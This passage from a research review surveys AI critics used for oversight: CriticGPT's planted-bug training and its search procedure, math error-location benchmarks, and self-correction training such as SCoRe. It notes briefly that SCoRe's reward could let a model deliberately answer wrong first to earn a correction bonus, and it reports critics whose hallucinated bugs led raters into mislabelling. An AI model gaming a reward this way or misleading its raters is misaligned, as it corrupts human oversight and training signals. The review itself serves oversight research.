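5. A reward model learns to predict the overall rankings.
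6. A reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO adjusts the critic so that it writes critiques the reward model scores highly.

In one example, the original function returns n separate empty lists. The contractor rewrites it as `[[]] * n`, which looks the same when printed but contains n references to a single list, so an item added to one appears in all of them. A critique that explains this bug is more useful than one that nitpicks the function's name for not being very descriptive.

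OpenAI did not strictly enforce the rule in step 3, and the rule is fairly lenient, since a bug still qualifies if the critic catches it two times out of three. The rule still made the bugs noticeably harder for both the models and the researchers to spot. The team twice replaced the critic that contractors tested against, so some bugs are ones ChatGPT could miss and others are ones an early CriticGPT could miss.

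The training data contained roughly 13,000 answers and 45,000 model-written critiques, estimated by dividing the paper's token totals by its averages (a token is a word or a piece of one). This is much less data than a chatbot is trained on. Contractors tended to rate the critique made from their own description higher than independent raters did, although they sometimes judged a model's critique to be better.

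### Why not use the code as it was?

A contractor who plants a bug in ChatGPT's code knows at least one problem that a good critique has to mention. Reviewing the code unaltered would have been simpler and more realistic, but contractors may then be unable to check an obscure claim, or fail to notice that every critique missed the important problem. Style can also sway them when substance is hard to assess. Many unaltered answers have no serious bug, so they teach a critic little.

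Two contractors comparing the same pair of critiques often disagreed about which was better when the code was a poorly rated answer from the training data. They agreed significantly more often when the code had a planted bug with a written description. McAleese and colleagues also trained critics without any tampered code, and these did worse on both planted and natural bugs. They suspect that the noisier rankings produced a worse reward model. This comparison used GPT-4 in place of human raters, so it is somewhat weaker evidence than the main results, but the gap was large.

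Because CriticGPT was trained on planted bugs, it learned to leave out many types of error that contractors rarely inserted, so its advantage over ChatGPT was larger on planted bugs than on natural ones. A critic of formal world models trained on planted flaws would presumably also be best at finding the kinds of flaws its trainers had thought of.

Tampering might also have left traces that a critic could learn to recognise instead of learning to find bugs. To test for this, the team trained classifiers to detect altered code. Small models did poorly and performance improved smoothly with size, so the edits were not obvious.

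The classifiers' scores were a poor predictor of what the critics could catch. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. Critiques of code often contained information that the scores lacked, unlike in the 2022 experiments on summaries, where the model's critiques left out information that its scores contained.

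### Choosing how many problems to report

A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an imaginary one. Throughout the project, McAleese and colleagues found that models that invented more bugs also caught more. So they built a search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search, that lets the user choose the balance between catching and inventing bugs after training.

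It relies on the format of the critiques, which quote a passage of the code and then comment on it. The search works like this:

1. The program writes the mark that opens a quotation, which forces the model to pick a passage and say something about it. It samples four versions.
2. The reward model scores the four, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program reopens each of these two critiques, removing the end marker and any closing paragraph that quotes nothing. It adds another opening mark and samples four continuations of each, so the model has to find one more thing to criticise.
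4. Selection and continuation repeat until there have been four rounds of sampling in all.

The first round produces 4 critiques and each of the other three produces 2 × 4 = 8, which makes 28. From these the program picks the critique with the highest value of

reward model's score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

The modifier is the bonus for each passage a critique quotes. In a made-up example, one critique quotes two passages and gets 1.0 from the reward model, while another quotes five and gets 0.4. With a modifier of 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the short critique ranks higher, but raising the modifier to 0.3 makes them 1.6 and 1.9 and puts the long one ahead. A long critique still needs a decent score from the reward model, so padding it with obvious nonsense shouldn't help.

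McAleese and colleagues tried four values of the modifier, which gave critiques averaging two, three, four and five quoted passages. As the modifier rises, critiques become more comprehensive but contain more spurious claims. Most of the reported results use the setting that averages four passages. Nobody knows which setting would be best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would require collecting human ratings and training on them separately for each setting.

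The search and the training had different effects. Without the search, CriticGPT was more cautious than the ChatGPT of the time, with higher precision and lower recall, and it could be less comprehensive on natural bugs. But that ChatGPT had received much more training. CriticGPT without search had both higher precision and higher recall than a version of ChatGPT trained on a similar scale. Adding the search to ChatGPT also helped, though it reached fewer of the good combinations of precision and recall than CriticGPT with search.

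The rates of spurious claims measure the share of critiques with at least one fake problem, because that is what the rating form asked about. This makes long critiques look worse than their individual comments are. If one comment in ten is fake, and fakes occur independently, then 19% of two-comment critiques contain a fake, as do 41% of five-comment critiques. This effect may account for some of the measured trade-off, but a reader still has to work out which comments in a long critique are fake.

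### CriticGPT against paid reviewers

The contractors in the comparison came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes to write each review. They could run the code and consult reference manuals, and they declined 4% of the tasks. Other contractors, who could see a description of the known bug, then rated the human and model critiques four at a time without knowing their source.

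On planted bugs, raters preferred the model's critique to the human one more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, which was only prompted for a critique, both caught many more of these bugs than people did. McAleese and colleagues describe the gap only as substantial, and their bar chart of catch rates has no printed values. If anything, step 3 of the tampering process biased this test against the models, because it removed bugs that an existing critic always found but not bugs that people always found.

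"LLM Critics Help Find LLM Bugs" also estimates that critic training improved the model about as much as a 30-fold increase in the computing used for pre-training, the stage when a model first learns to predict text. That is a large gain for a fine-tuning run that used less computing than ChatGPT's.

The results were closer for natural bugs. These were errors in ChatGPT's code that an earlier rater had noticed and described, so people could evidently find them.

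| Comparison on natural bugs | First one preferred | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT vs unaided contractor | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT vs unaided contractor | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT vs ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

A 69% interval is about half as wide as the usual 95% one. The 95% interval for the top row would run from roughly 58% to 67%, still clearly above an even split. The "63%" often quoted for CriticGPT can mean either the top row or the bottom one. The paper's abstract gives it for the comparison with humans, while OpenAI's public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), gives it for the comparison with ChatGPT.

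These rates measure preference, so a critique can win because it found the bug or because it made fewer silly complaints when both found it. Both test sets also consist entirely of code with known bugs. They show that the critic added false bug reports to correct ones, but they can't show how often it objects to code with nothing wrong in it. A rater checking ordinary ChatGPT answers, many of them fine, would want to know that false-alarm rate.

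McAleese and colleagues read the human reviews to see why people had done so badly. They blame, in order of importance, short reviews, gaps in knowledge (of a particular Python library, for instance) and the difficulty of some bugs. They think one could surely find people who would beat the models. The result is therefore weak evidence about the best reviewers, but it applies to typical paid ones, whose ratings were used to train ChatGPT.

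### Invented bugs

In one sample review from the paper, CriticGPT correctly objected to the file path check in the /safedir program described earlier. It also complained that the function opened files only for reading and that printing an error message could leak sensitive details, and it ended by saying that the issues must be fixed. McAleese and colleagues say it overstated the severity of the other two issues.

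CriticGPT made two specific complaints about a short encryption program written by a person. It said that the import used an outdated library name, which risked a clash with an older, insecure library, and that the code discarded the tag that lets a recipient detect tampering. According to the figure caption, at least one comment in this review describes a bug that isn't there. Both complaints are fluent and technical, so a rater who did not know the library would have trouble deciding which to believe.

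OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing hallucinated problems. An invented bug can therefore waste a reviewer's time and also lead to a bad rating for a sound program, which the reward model then learns from.

### Looking again at "flawless" answers

The experiment closest to real use tested CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. Most of these did not involve code, so they were unlike the tasks the critic had trained on. CriticGPT, without the search procedure, wrote one critique of each answer. When it claimed to have found a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate run without critiques, a second rater marked down only 6% of the answers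 that the first had called flawless.

The denominators differ. The 24% is a share of the answers that the critic flagged, which makes it a kind of precision, and the 6% is a share of all the "flawless" answers, which makes it an estimate of the base rate. Putting both into the formula from the first section gives a rough idea of the critic's quality:

- odds that a flagged answer is seriously flawed: 24 / 76 ≈ 0.32
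- odds before flagging: 6 / 94 ≈ 0.064
- recall / false-alarm rate ≈ 0.32 / 0.064 ≈ 5

CriticGPT was about five times as likely to flag a seriously flawed answer as any other answer. The other answers include some with small flaws, and flagging one of those counts as a false alarm. For the imaginary critic in the first section, this ratio was 8.

The ratio of five is probably too high. Unaided raters overlook flaws, so the true base rate is likely to be above 6%. If they overlook half of the serious flaws, the base rate is 12% and the ratio falls to about 2.3. Some reviewers may also have marked answers down because a confident critique persuaded them. Showing reviewers the flagged answers without the critiques would have tested for this, but McAleese and colleagues do not report doing so.

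The result is still useful for OpenAI's purposes, because rechecking flagged answers found serious problems four times as often as rechecking random answers, even on unfamiliar kinds of task. Starting with the flags whose critiques the reward model scored highest turned up more problems and fewer hallucinations. But about three in four flags did not lead to a substantial change in the rating.

### People working with the critic

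In the team experiment, contractors began with a critique from CriticGPT, which they could edit. Most often they kept a comment as it was or deleted it, and less often they reworded one or added their own.

Raters found critiques by people working with CriticGPT substantially more comprehensive than those by people working alone, and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own. The teams reported fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than CriticGPT did, though more than people working alone. No setting of the length modifier made CriticGPT alone as comprehensive with as few nitpicks and invented bugs. People improved CriticGPT's critiques mainly by removing points from them.

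The team therefore usually missed what the critic missed. If people mostly delete the critic's reports, the team's recall can hardly rise above the critic's, and may fall below it if they delete a true one. This works well for RLHF, where a false bug report spoils a label and there are always more answers to rate, but much less well for reviewing a formal world model, where a single missed error can invalidate a proof. The experiment can't show whether people would add more if they reviewed the code before seeing the critique. They might find different bugs, or write the same short reviews as the unaided contractors.

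According to the announcement, people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This figure, 60.4% in the table, is how often another contractor preferred the assisted critique to the unaided one. CriticGPT alone scored 62.8% against unaided people on the same measure, and the two intervals overlap, so adding a person did not make the critiques more popular overall. Teams did invent bugs less often than CriticGPT alone.

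### Where the critic did not help

All of these experiments rest on the assumption that finding more bugs leads to better ratings. McAleese and colleagues tested this directly on competition programming, where a test suite shows which program is correct. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to choose the correct one and could not run the code.

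The critiques made no significant difference. The critic was an early version without the search procedure, and it wrote only one critique per solution, so this did not test CriticGPT at its best. But McAleese and colleagues suspect a more basic problem, that the critic could not spot the bugs in the failed attempts with the computing it was given. ChatGPT rarely solved problems this hard, so they had to sample a great many attempts to get a correct one, and they gave the critic far less computing than that.

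This result matters more for formal world models than its place in an appendix suggests. Language models will probably write such models by generating many candidates and discarding those that fail an automatic check. The errors that remain would be the ones that are hard to see, so a critic that reads the final version once would be at the same disadvantage as the critic in this experiment. Checking may still take less work than writing, since a critic only has to find one real fault, but one quick pass was not enough here.

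### Which limits did later work remove?

McAleese and colleagues list several limits of their work. The programs were short, averaging between 300 and 400 tokens, and the critic had no other files to consult. Planted bugs differ from natural ones. Training reduced the rate of nitpicks and hallucinated bugs, but the absolute rate was "still quite high". They also did not study bugs spread over many lines, which are hard to point to.

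Later work at OpenAI removed the first of these. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the code reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's programming system. Trębacz, who designed CriticGPT's search procedure, and her colleagues write that CriticGPT was built for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". The Codex reviewer can read the whole codebase and run programs. When the team gave a GPT-5 model these abilities, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the proposed change.

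Trębacz and colleagues managed false alarms by deliberately giving up some recall so that developers would trust the comments they did see. Developers now change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. For the automatic checks used in training models, Trębacz and colleagues instead recommend catching as many mistakes as possible and tolerating more false alarms. This partly answers the question McAleese and colleagues left open about the right balance for training, but the recommendation is a design judgement, not backed by a comparison of models trained at different settings.

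Progress on natural errors is partial. People judged the Codex reviewer's comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects, where no bugs had been planted, but its recall was still measured against issues that reviewers had already identified. OpenAI never released CriticGPT's data because it came from ChatGPT's production training, so outside groups could not repeat the experiments on the same bugs. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides annotated errors for research on this kind of oversight.

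CriticGPT's difficulty with bugs spread over many lines remains its most relevant limit for formal world models. It attaches every comment to a quoted passage, and its search procedure forces it to keep quoting. That works for the door model, where a critic can quote the rule for unlocking and object that it doesn't require a key. It works less well if the model has no rule for something that matters, such as a second person who can lock the door again from outside.

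## 2024–2026: locating mistakes in mathematical reasoning

CriticGPT's reviews were hard to score because a person had to read each comment and decide whether it was true. Reviews of mathematics are easier to score because researchers can number the steps of a solution, ask a critic for the number of the first wrong one, and compare its answer with an expert's. Researchers did this for puzzles in 2023 with the BIG-Bench Mistake dataset. From December 2024, several groups did it for competition mathematics and then for full proofs. The strongest critics now reject most flawed proofs, but some leading models still accept more than half of them.

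### The test

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known version. The critic receives a problem and a solution whose steps are numbered from 0. It must reply with the number of the earliest step that contains an error, or −1 if every step is correct.

One problem asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Step 1 of the solution correctly subtracts 360 and gets cos 208°. Step 2 claims that cos θ always equals cos (180° − θ), which turns 208 into −28, and step 3 turns −28 into 28. The rule in step 2 is false because the two cosines have opposite signs, so the critic should identify step 2 as the mistake. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, caught the error by testing the rule on 30°, where it fails.

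Step 3 shows why the test requires critics to find only the first error. The step is valid on its own, because the cosines of −28° and 28° are equal, but it uses a wrong number. Experts could disagree about whether that makes it an error, whereas the solution clearly goes wrong at step 2.

Zheng and colleagues drew problems from four public test sets, ranging from school exercises (GSM8K) to olympiad-level questions (Omni-MATH). Twelve open models wrote the solutions, and the team picked equal numbers with right and wrong final answers. Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics then looked for the first error in each solution, using a reference solution. Three annotators read each one, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three annotators agreed. Of the 3,400 that remained, 2,221 were flawed and 1,179 were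 sound.

Many of the flawed solutions had reached the right answer, so checking only the final answer would have missed their mistakes. Among solutions with a right final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

### Why flagging everything earns nothing

The score combines two rates. Let *f* be the share of flawed solutions in which the critic names exactly the right step, and *s* the share of sound solutions that it passes. The score is their harmonic mean:

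score = 2 × f × s / (f + s)

A critic that flags every solution has *s* = 0, so it scores zero however good it is at finding errors. A critic that passes every solution has *f* = 0 and also scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50%. Zheng and colleagues call this score F1, although the usual F1 combines recall with precision. Because *f* and *s* have separate denominators, the score does not depend on the share of solutions that are flawed.

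The table shows some of the first results, from December 2024. The middle columns pool the four sets, weighted by size, while the score is the average over the sets.

| Critic | Flawed solutions with the first error correctly named | Sound solutions not passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 80% | 5% | 87.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 66% | 27% | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 28% | 61.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37% | 6% | 58.0 |
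| Llama 3 8B | 29% | 93% | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 3% | 1% | 6.7 |

Of the two weakest critics, Llama 3 8B flagged nearly everything as wrong and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B flagged almost nothing. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B have similar scores, but GPT-4o found more of the errors and raised over four times as many false alarms. The score treats missed errors and false alarms alike, so it is a poor guide for anyone who cares more about one than the other.

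The first column, like the BIG-Bench Mistake scores, is stricter than recall.

### A test that has stopped separating critics

Newer models have not beaten o1-mini's 87.9 in the comparisons published since. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested four current commercial models on *ProcessBench*. Claude Sonnet 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 scored between 84.5 and 84.9, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.8. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on human labels of mathematical steps scored 83.0.

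Critics are unlikely to have got worse in two years, and a tiny model is unlikely to be nearly as good as Fable 5.1. The prompt may explain part of these results, since Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues asked for a verdict on every step instead of a single number. The labels probably explain another part. The first three annotators agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that stayed in the benchmark, and Zheng and colleagues warn that some labels may be wrong. Once critics are about as reliable as the labels, a higher score mostly means that a critic agrees more often with the annotators' judgement calls.

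Learned verifiers that score individual steps, known as process reward models, have caught up a good deal. The best one in the original paper scored 56.5. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.8 for a model that identifies the first error in about 71% of flawed solutions and fails to pass about 16% of sound ones. The harder tests suggest that scores like this are a poor guide to how well a model finds errors in proofs.

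### Olympiad proofs

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) draws on 80 problems from recent olympiads, most of which have no short answer to check. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and the team kept 200 of them, totaling 1,860 steps. The firm Turing supplied 52 annotators, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. They spent about 90 minutes grading each solution, followed by three rounds of review.

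Under the strict marking, a step counted as wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake or used a theorem without meeting its conditions. By this standard, 42% of the steps were wrong, and the published percentages imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions were correct at every step.

Some critics that had scored fairly well on *ProcessBench* did much worse here. At naming the first error, Llama 3.3 70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a leading process reward model, fell from 78.3 to 37.3. GPT-5 did best. When it labelled every step, it caught 78.7% of the incorrect steps and flagged 5.7% of the correct ones. If a solution counts as rejected when any step is flagged, GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions and 6 of the 42 sound ones.

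Despite those impressive figures, 10 of the 46 solutions GPT-5 passed were flawed, an accepted-error rate of 22%. The rate is high because most of the solutions it reviewed were flawed. AI-written world models may well have a high rate of flaws too, and then even a critic this good would leave readers with real doubt about anything it passed.

Locating the error was harder than noticing that there was one. GPT-5 correctly identified the first wrong step in 62.7% of the flawed solutions when asked for it directly. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found a similar gap for AI agents that use tools. Gemini 3 Flash judged 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of cases.

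The wording of the request also mattered. When asked for the first incorrect step, or −1 if there was none, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to pass 20 of the 42 sound solutions. When asked to label each step correct or incorrect, it flagged only 8 of the 42. It located the first error about equally often either way (83 and 81 of the 158 flawed solutions). Like the self-correction prompts of 2023, a request to find the wrong step may suggest that there is one. More reasoning also helped. The open model gpt-oss-120B's combined score on individual steps rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest.

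It is unclear whether critics have improved on these proofs since GPT-5. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of sound solutions passed. The four 2026 models they tested scored between 81.0% and 86.0%, while GPT-5 scored 89.7% in the original study. The prompts differed, and with only 42 sound solutions, one extra false alarm lowers balanced accuracy by 1.2 points, so the lower scores are weak evidence of a decline, and they don't show progress.

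Critics have more trouble catching mistakes by stronger models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both caught the smallest share of wrong steps in solutions that Gemini had written. All the critics found mistakes easiest to spot in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest author. Gupta and Joshi cite a more extreme case, a verifier with no answer key whose rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them got stronger. Recall therefore depends on both the critic and the author, and a measured figure may not hold once the author is upgraded.

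### A wrong step that passed, and a right one that failed

In one *Hard2Verify* solution, Claude Sonnet 4 tries to prove that only even integers have a certain property by splitting the other numbers into cases. It writes every α that is not an even integer as m + β, where m is odd and 2/3 ≤ β < 1. The annotators marked this step wrong because it ignored the case where m is even and β lies between 0 and 1/3, which includes numbers such as 2.2 (m = 2, β = 0.2).

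Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open critic, accepted the step, which looks like ordinary mathematics but omits a case. It also accepted a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at one point and then treated them as equal everywhere. That doesn't follow, since x² and x are equal at 1 but are different functions. Pandit and colleagues repeatedly found the critic accepting claims that the solution had only partly justified. The door model's missing key is the same sort of gap.

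Critics also reject sound steps. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues describe how this can happen when a verifier reads a solution only up to the step it is judging. A better solution to the cosine problem might suggest in one step that n could be 28, then reject that value in the next because cos 28° is positive while cos 208° is negative, and reach the correct answer, 152. A verifier that stops reading at the suggestion would treat it as a wrong answer and report the first error there.

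In their measurements, a verifier that could not see the later steps put the error in the wrong place in 37.6% of cases, and letting it read ahead cut this to 15.7%. They attribute most of the improvement to detours of this kind. Whether a discarded guess counts as an error is partly a matter of convention, so some of these false alarms would count as correct under a different marking scheme.

A proof checker can reject a sound step because of an error in translating it into formal code. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had models write each proof step in both English and the formal language Lean, then labelled the English version by whether Lean accepted the formal one. They had Claude Opus 5 audit samples of the rejected steps without seeing the labels. In one group, where the formal version had applied an equation in the wrong direction, Opus judged 28 of 30 English steps to be sound. The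 team removed that group and three similar ones. In each of the two largest remaining groups, Opus still judged 13 of 30 to be sound. The team accepts that most of these were correct, although an auditor that tends to accept steps would also produce similar numbers.

This matters for the benchmark of 100 correct and 100 incorrect proofs that the team built with the same method. Each of the four commercial models labelled every step correctly in 72% to 80% of the proofs. All four made errors on a shared set of 26 proofs, either because the models have the same weakness or because the labels are wrong. An expert would have to read those proofs to find out.

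### Which way critics err

VerifierBench, part of *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), contains 888 expert-labelled proofs written by language models, compared with 200 solutions in *Hard2Verify*. The proofs are at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level. Annotators with PhD-level training read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors, which invalidate the proof, from recoverable ones such as a slip in notation. A proof with only recoverable errors can still be valid, and a critic that rejects a valid proof over such an error has raised a false alarm.

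The table sets these results beside those from *Hard2Verify*, counting whole solutions in both.

| Test and critic | Flawed solutions rejected (recall) | Sound solutions rejected (false-alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|
| *Hard2Verify*: GPT-5 | 93.7% | 14.3% |
| *Hard2Verify*: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.5% | 19.0% |
| *Hard2Verify*: Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.9% | 2.4% |
| *Hard2Verify*: GPT-4.1 | 20.3% | 2.4% |
| VerifierBench: GPT-5.5, highest effort | 73.3% | 21.1% |
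| VerifierBench: DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 21.9% |
| VerifierBench: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 6.0% |
| VerifierBench: Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 3.6% |

Most of these critics lean towards accepting, some heavily. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted about 62% of the invalid proofs, although it ranked second among the tested models at writing undergraduate proofs. The weaker critics in *Hard2Verify* leaned further that way and called almost every step correct.

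One upside of this lean is that a flag from Opus 4.8 is better evidence of a real flaw than a flag from GPT-5.5. The ratio from the first section, recall over false-alarm rate, is about 10.5 for Opus and 3.5 for GPT-5.5. But in a batch where half the proofs are invalid, 39% of the proofs that Opus passes would be invalid, against 25% for GPT-5.5. Opus is therefore better for choosing which complaints to investigate. GPT-5.5 is better for deciding whether to rely on a proof, though neither is good enough alone.

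Kong and colleagues also checked whether critics rejected proofs for the right reasons. GPT-5.5's recall fell from 73.3% to 55.1% when its explanation had to match the experts' account of the error, so about a quarter of its correct rejections rested on a wrong or incomplete reason.

These rates may understate the critics' performance. To find challenging cases, Kong and colleagues ran a smaller verifier over each proof several times and kept only the proofs on which its verdicts varied. This removed the obviously good and obviously bad proofs, on which critics would presumably have done better.

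Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that model-based verifiers lean towards accepting responses, and the proof studies found the same. The survey also reports that one learned verifier, AceMath-7B-RM, leaned the other way, wrongly accepting only 2.0% of incorrect responses but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones. The incorrect responses in that test were artificially corrupted, which may have made them easy to spot. Some general models are also exceptions. GPT-5.2 rejected 33% of the valid proofs in VerifierBench, and in 2024 Llama 3 8B objected to nearly everything. The lean towards accepting is therefore common, but training and prompts can reverse it, so anyone who plans to rely on a critic has to measure that critic's bias.

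In a benchmark called QEDBench, language models acting as judges gave nearly perfect marks to some demonstrably false derivations, according to a second-hand account in *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026), a draft on using language models for economic theory.

### When nobody asks for a critique

The critics discussed so far were all asked to look for errors. Chen, Wu and Chang (2026), in *RPCBench*, tested whether models notice a flaw when asked to do something else, in this case recommend films, books, news, shops or products. Two language models wrote sensible requests and then introduced one false or missing premise into each. In one example, a user wants a book with type larger than 12 points, but the catalogue doesn't record type size. A good reply points this out instead of recommending a book and inventing its type size.

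Eleven models answered 4,623 flawed requests, and three other models scored the replies. On average, the models noticed the bad premise 51.5% of the time. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, noticed it 60.0% of the time, and five others came within about one percentage point of that. The models did worst when the request left out something the recommendation depended on.

The models had trouble noticing that anything was wrong, but when GPT-5.5 did notice, it scored 0.92 out of 1 for identifying the cause. On olympiad proofs, GPT-5 had the opposite problem. It rejected 94% of the flawed solutions but often pointed to the wrong step. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but being told to look for errors probably accounts for some of the gap. Koren cites a similar result from BrokenMath, a benchmark that asks models to prove false theorems. The strongest model tested still produced a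 "proof" about 29% of the time.

An AI system proving something from a formal world model is in much the same position as these recommenders, because its task is to use premises that someone else supplied. These results suggest that it would often rely on a missing key in its proof without pointing out the problem, so a separate review with an explicit instruction to look for flaws is worth doing.

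## 2024–2026: training models to check and correct their own work

In 2023, Huang and colleagues prompted language models to review their own reasoning, with no added training or outside help, and the models' scores fell. Developers have since trained models to correct themselves, mostly with reinforcement learning, and unaided correction now helps on some mathematics and programming problems. The clearest gains have come where a program or an expert could score answers during training. Correction loops without such scores still turn correct statements into errors.

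### Rewarding the second attempt

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, reported what they called the first significantly positive result for intrinsic self-correction. In their method, SCoRe, the model answers a problem, reads an instruction saying that its solution might contain an error and to correct it if so, and then answers again. The instruction is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong. During training, a program compares both answers with the correct one, but in tests the model gets no such help.

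In one example, the model has to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first gets the product, 192, but wrongly gives the remainder as 1. On the second attempt, it replaces 8 with its own remainder, 1, and gets 24, which leaves the correct remainder, 3.

Teaching revision by example did not work well. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own successful corrections, but it then changed more right answers to wrong ones than before, probably because every example involved a change. Adding examples in which the first and revised answers were both right prevented most of this damage but left almost no gain. They also tried training the model on wrong answers paired with right ones. It got better at fixing the stored mistakes but worse at fixing new ones it made itself.

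Plain reinforcement learning had a different problem. When the researchers rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved but the gap between them did not. A model can earn the same reward on training problems by improving a poor first answer or by giving its best answer at once and repeating it. Nothing in the reward favours correcting, and the model soon learned to leave its answers alone. SCoRe counters this in two stages:

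1. **Stage I** rewards the second answer only and heavily penalises the model if its first answers drift from those of the original model. The model can't raise its reward by answering better at once, so it has to learn to revise.
2. **Stage II** rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second, equal to α × (score of second answer − score of first answer). A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and α is a positive constant, ideally above 1.

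The second answer therefore earns 1 + α for correcting a mistake, 1 for staying right, 0 for staying wrong and −α for changing a right answer to a wrong one. If the rewards for both answers are added and α is above 1, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns more than two right ones, so a model could gain by getting the first answer wrong on purpose. The results show no sign of this, as first answers on the mathematics test were right 60.0% of the time both with and without the bonus.

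That test used 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition-style questions, and the published percentages convert into these counts:

| Method, on Gemini 1.5 Flash | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 263 | 23 | 79 | 207 |
| Self-Refine prompts | 264 | 16 | 21 | 259 |
| Fine-tuning on wrong–right pairs | 262 | 27 | 18 | 271 |
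| SCoRe | 300 | 29 | 7 | 322 |

The paper reports a gain of 15.6 percentage points because revision lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 afterward. Someone using the trained model gets only the 4.4-point gain from revision, or 22 more right answers out of 500. Most of the improvement came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, which fell from 79 cases to 7, while the number of wrong answers it corrected rose only from 23 to 29.

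SCoRe's model corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers (29 of 200) and changed 2.3% of its right ones to wrong (7 of 300), a ratio of about 6.2. By the break-even condition from 2023, a model with 60% of its first answers right gains accuracy from revision if that ratio is above 1.5. If the same rates held for a stronger model, revision would start to lower accuracy once about 86% of first answers were right.

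On HumanEval's 164 problems, most of the gain came from repairs. Before the training, Gemini 1.0 Pro fixed 13 incorrect programs and broke 8 correct ones. After it, the model fixed 25 and broke 5. Kumar and colleagues also compared revision with sampling more answers at an equal budget, which much of the work from 2023 had not done. On MATH, with 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over separate answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Sampling 16 answers, revising each one once and then voting raised it by 10.5 points.

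The contribution of each stage is less certain. Leaving out Stage I cut revision's gain from 4.4 to 2.2 points, and leaving out the bonus cut it to 2.6, but on 500 problems each difference is about ten answers. A model trained only on single attempts had the highest first-attempt score (61.8%), but revision lowered it to 59.4%.

### Correction without a second prompt

The reasoning models that have spread since 2025 can correct their work without the second prompt that SCoRe uses. Developers train them with rewards for correct final answers. The models write long working before they answer, and often go back over a step along the way.

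*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes reactive corrections, which follow an overt error such as a contradiction or a failed check, from proactive corrections, in which the model rechecks a step without a visible error. Proactive corrections were largely absent in standard models but appeared consistently in reasoning models, including Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 distillations (smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output).

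The count includes only working in which the model took a wrong path, corrected it and reached the right answer. It shows that the behaviour sometimes succeeds, but not how reliable it is, because it leaves out cases where a model abandoned a sound step. Proactive correction is still the more interesting behaviour for formal world models, because the door model's missing key would not trigger a reactive corrector.

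Training data may explain much of the difference between the two kinds of model. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in collections of training examples. In five ordinary collections, the median example contained none. In two large collections generated by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Most people leave false starts out of their written answers, so a model trained to imitate those answers gets few examples of someone noticing a mistake partway through.

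### The same error in a user's text and in the model's own

Tsui's main experiment put the same mistake in either the user's message or the model's own reply. In the simplest test, the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the matching test, the user only asks the question, and the experimenter starts the model's reply with "The answer is 3" and lets the model continue. In the published example, the model corrects the user at some length but ends its own reply without mentioning the mistake.

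The benchmark has 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 school mathematics problems with planted reasoning errors, and 448 problems with real errors from solutions that language models had written. For each model, Tsui calculated

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own text) / (accuracy with the error in the user's text)

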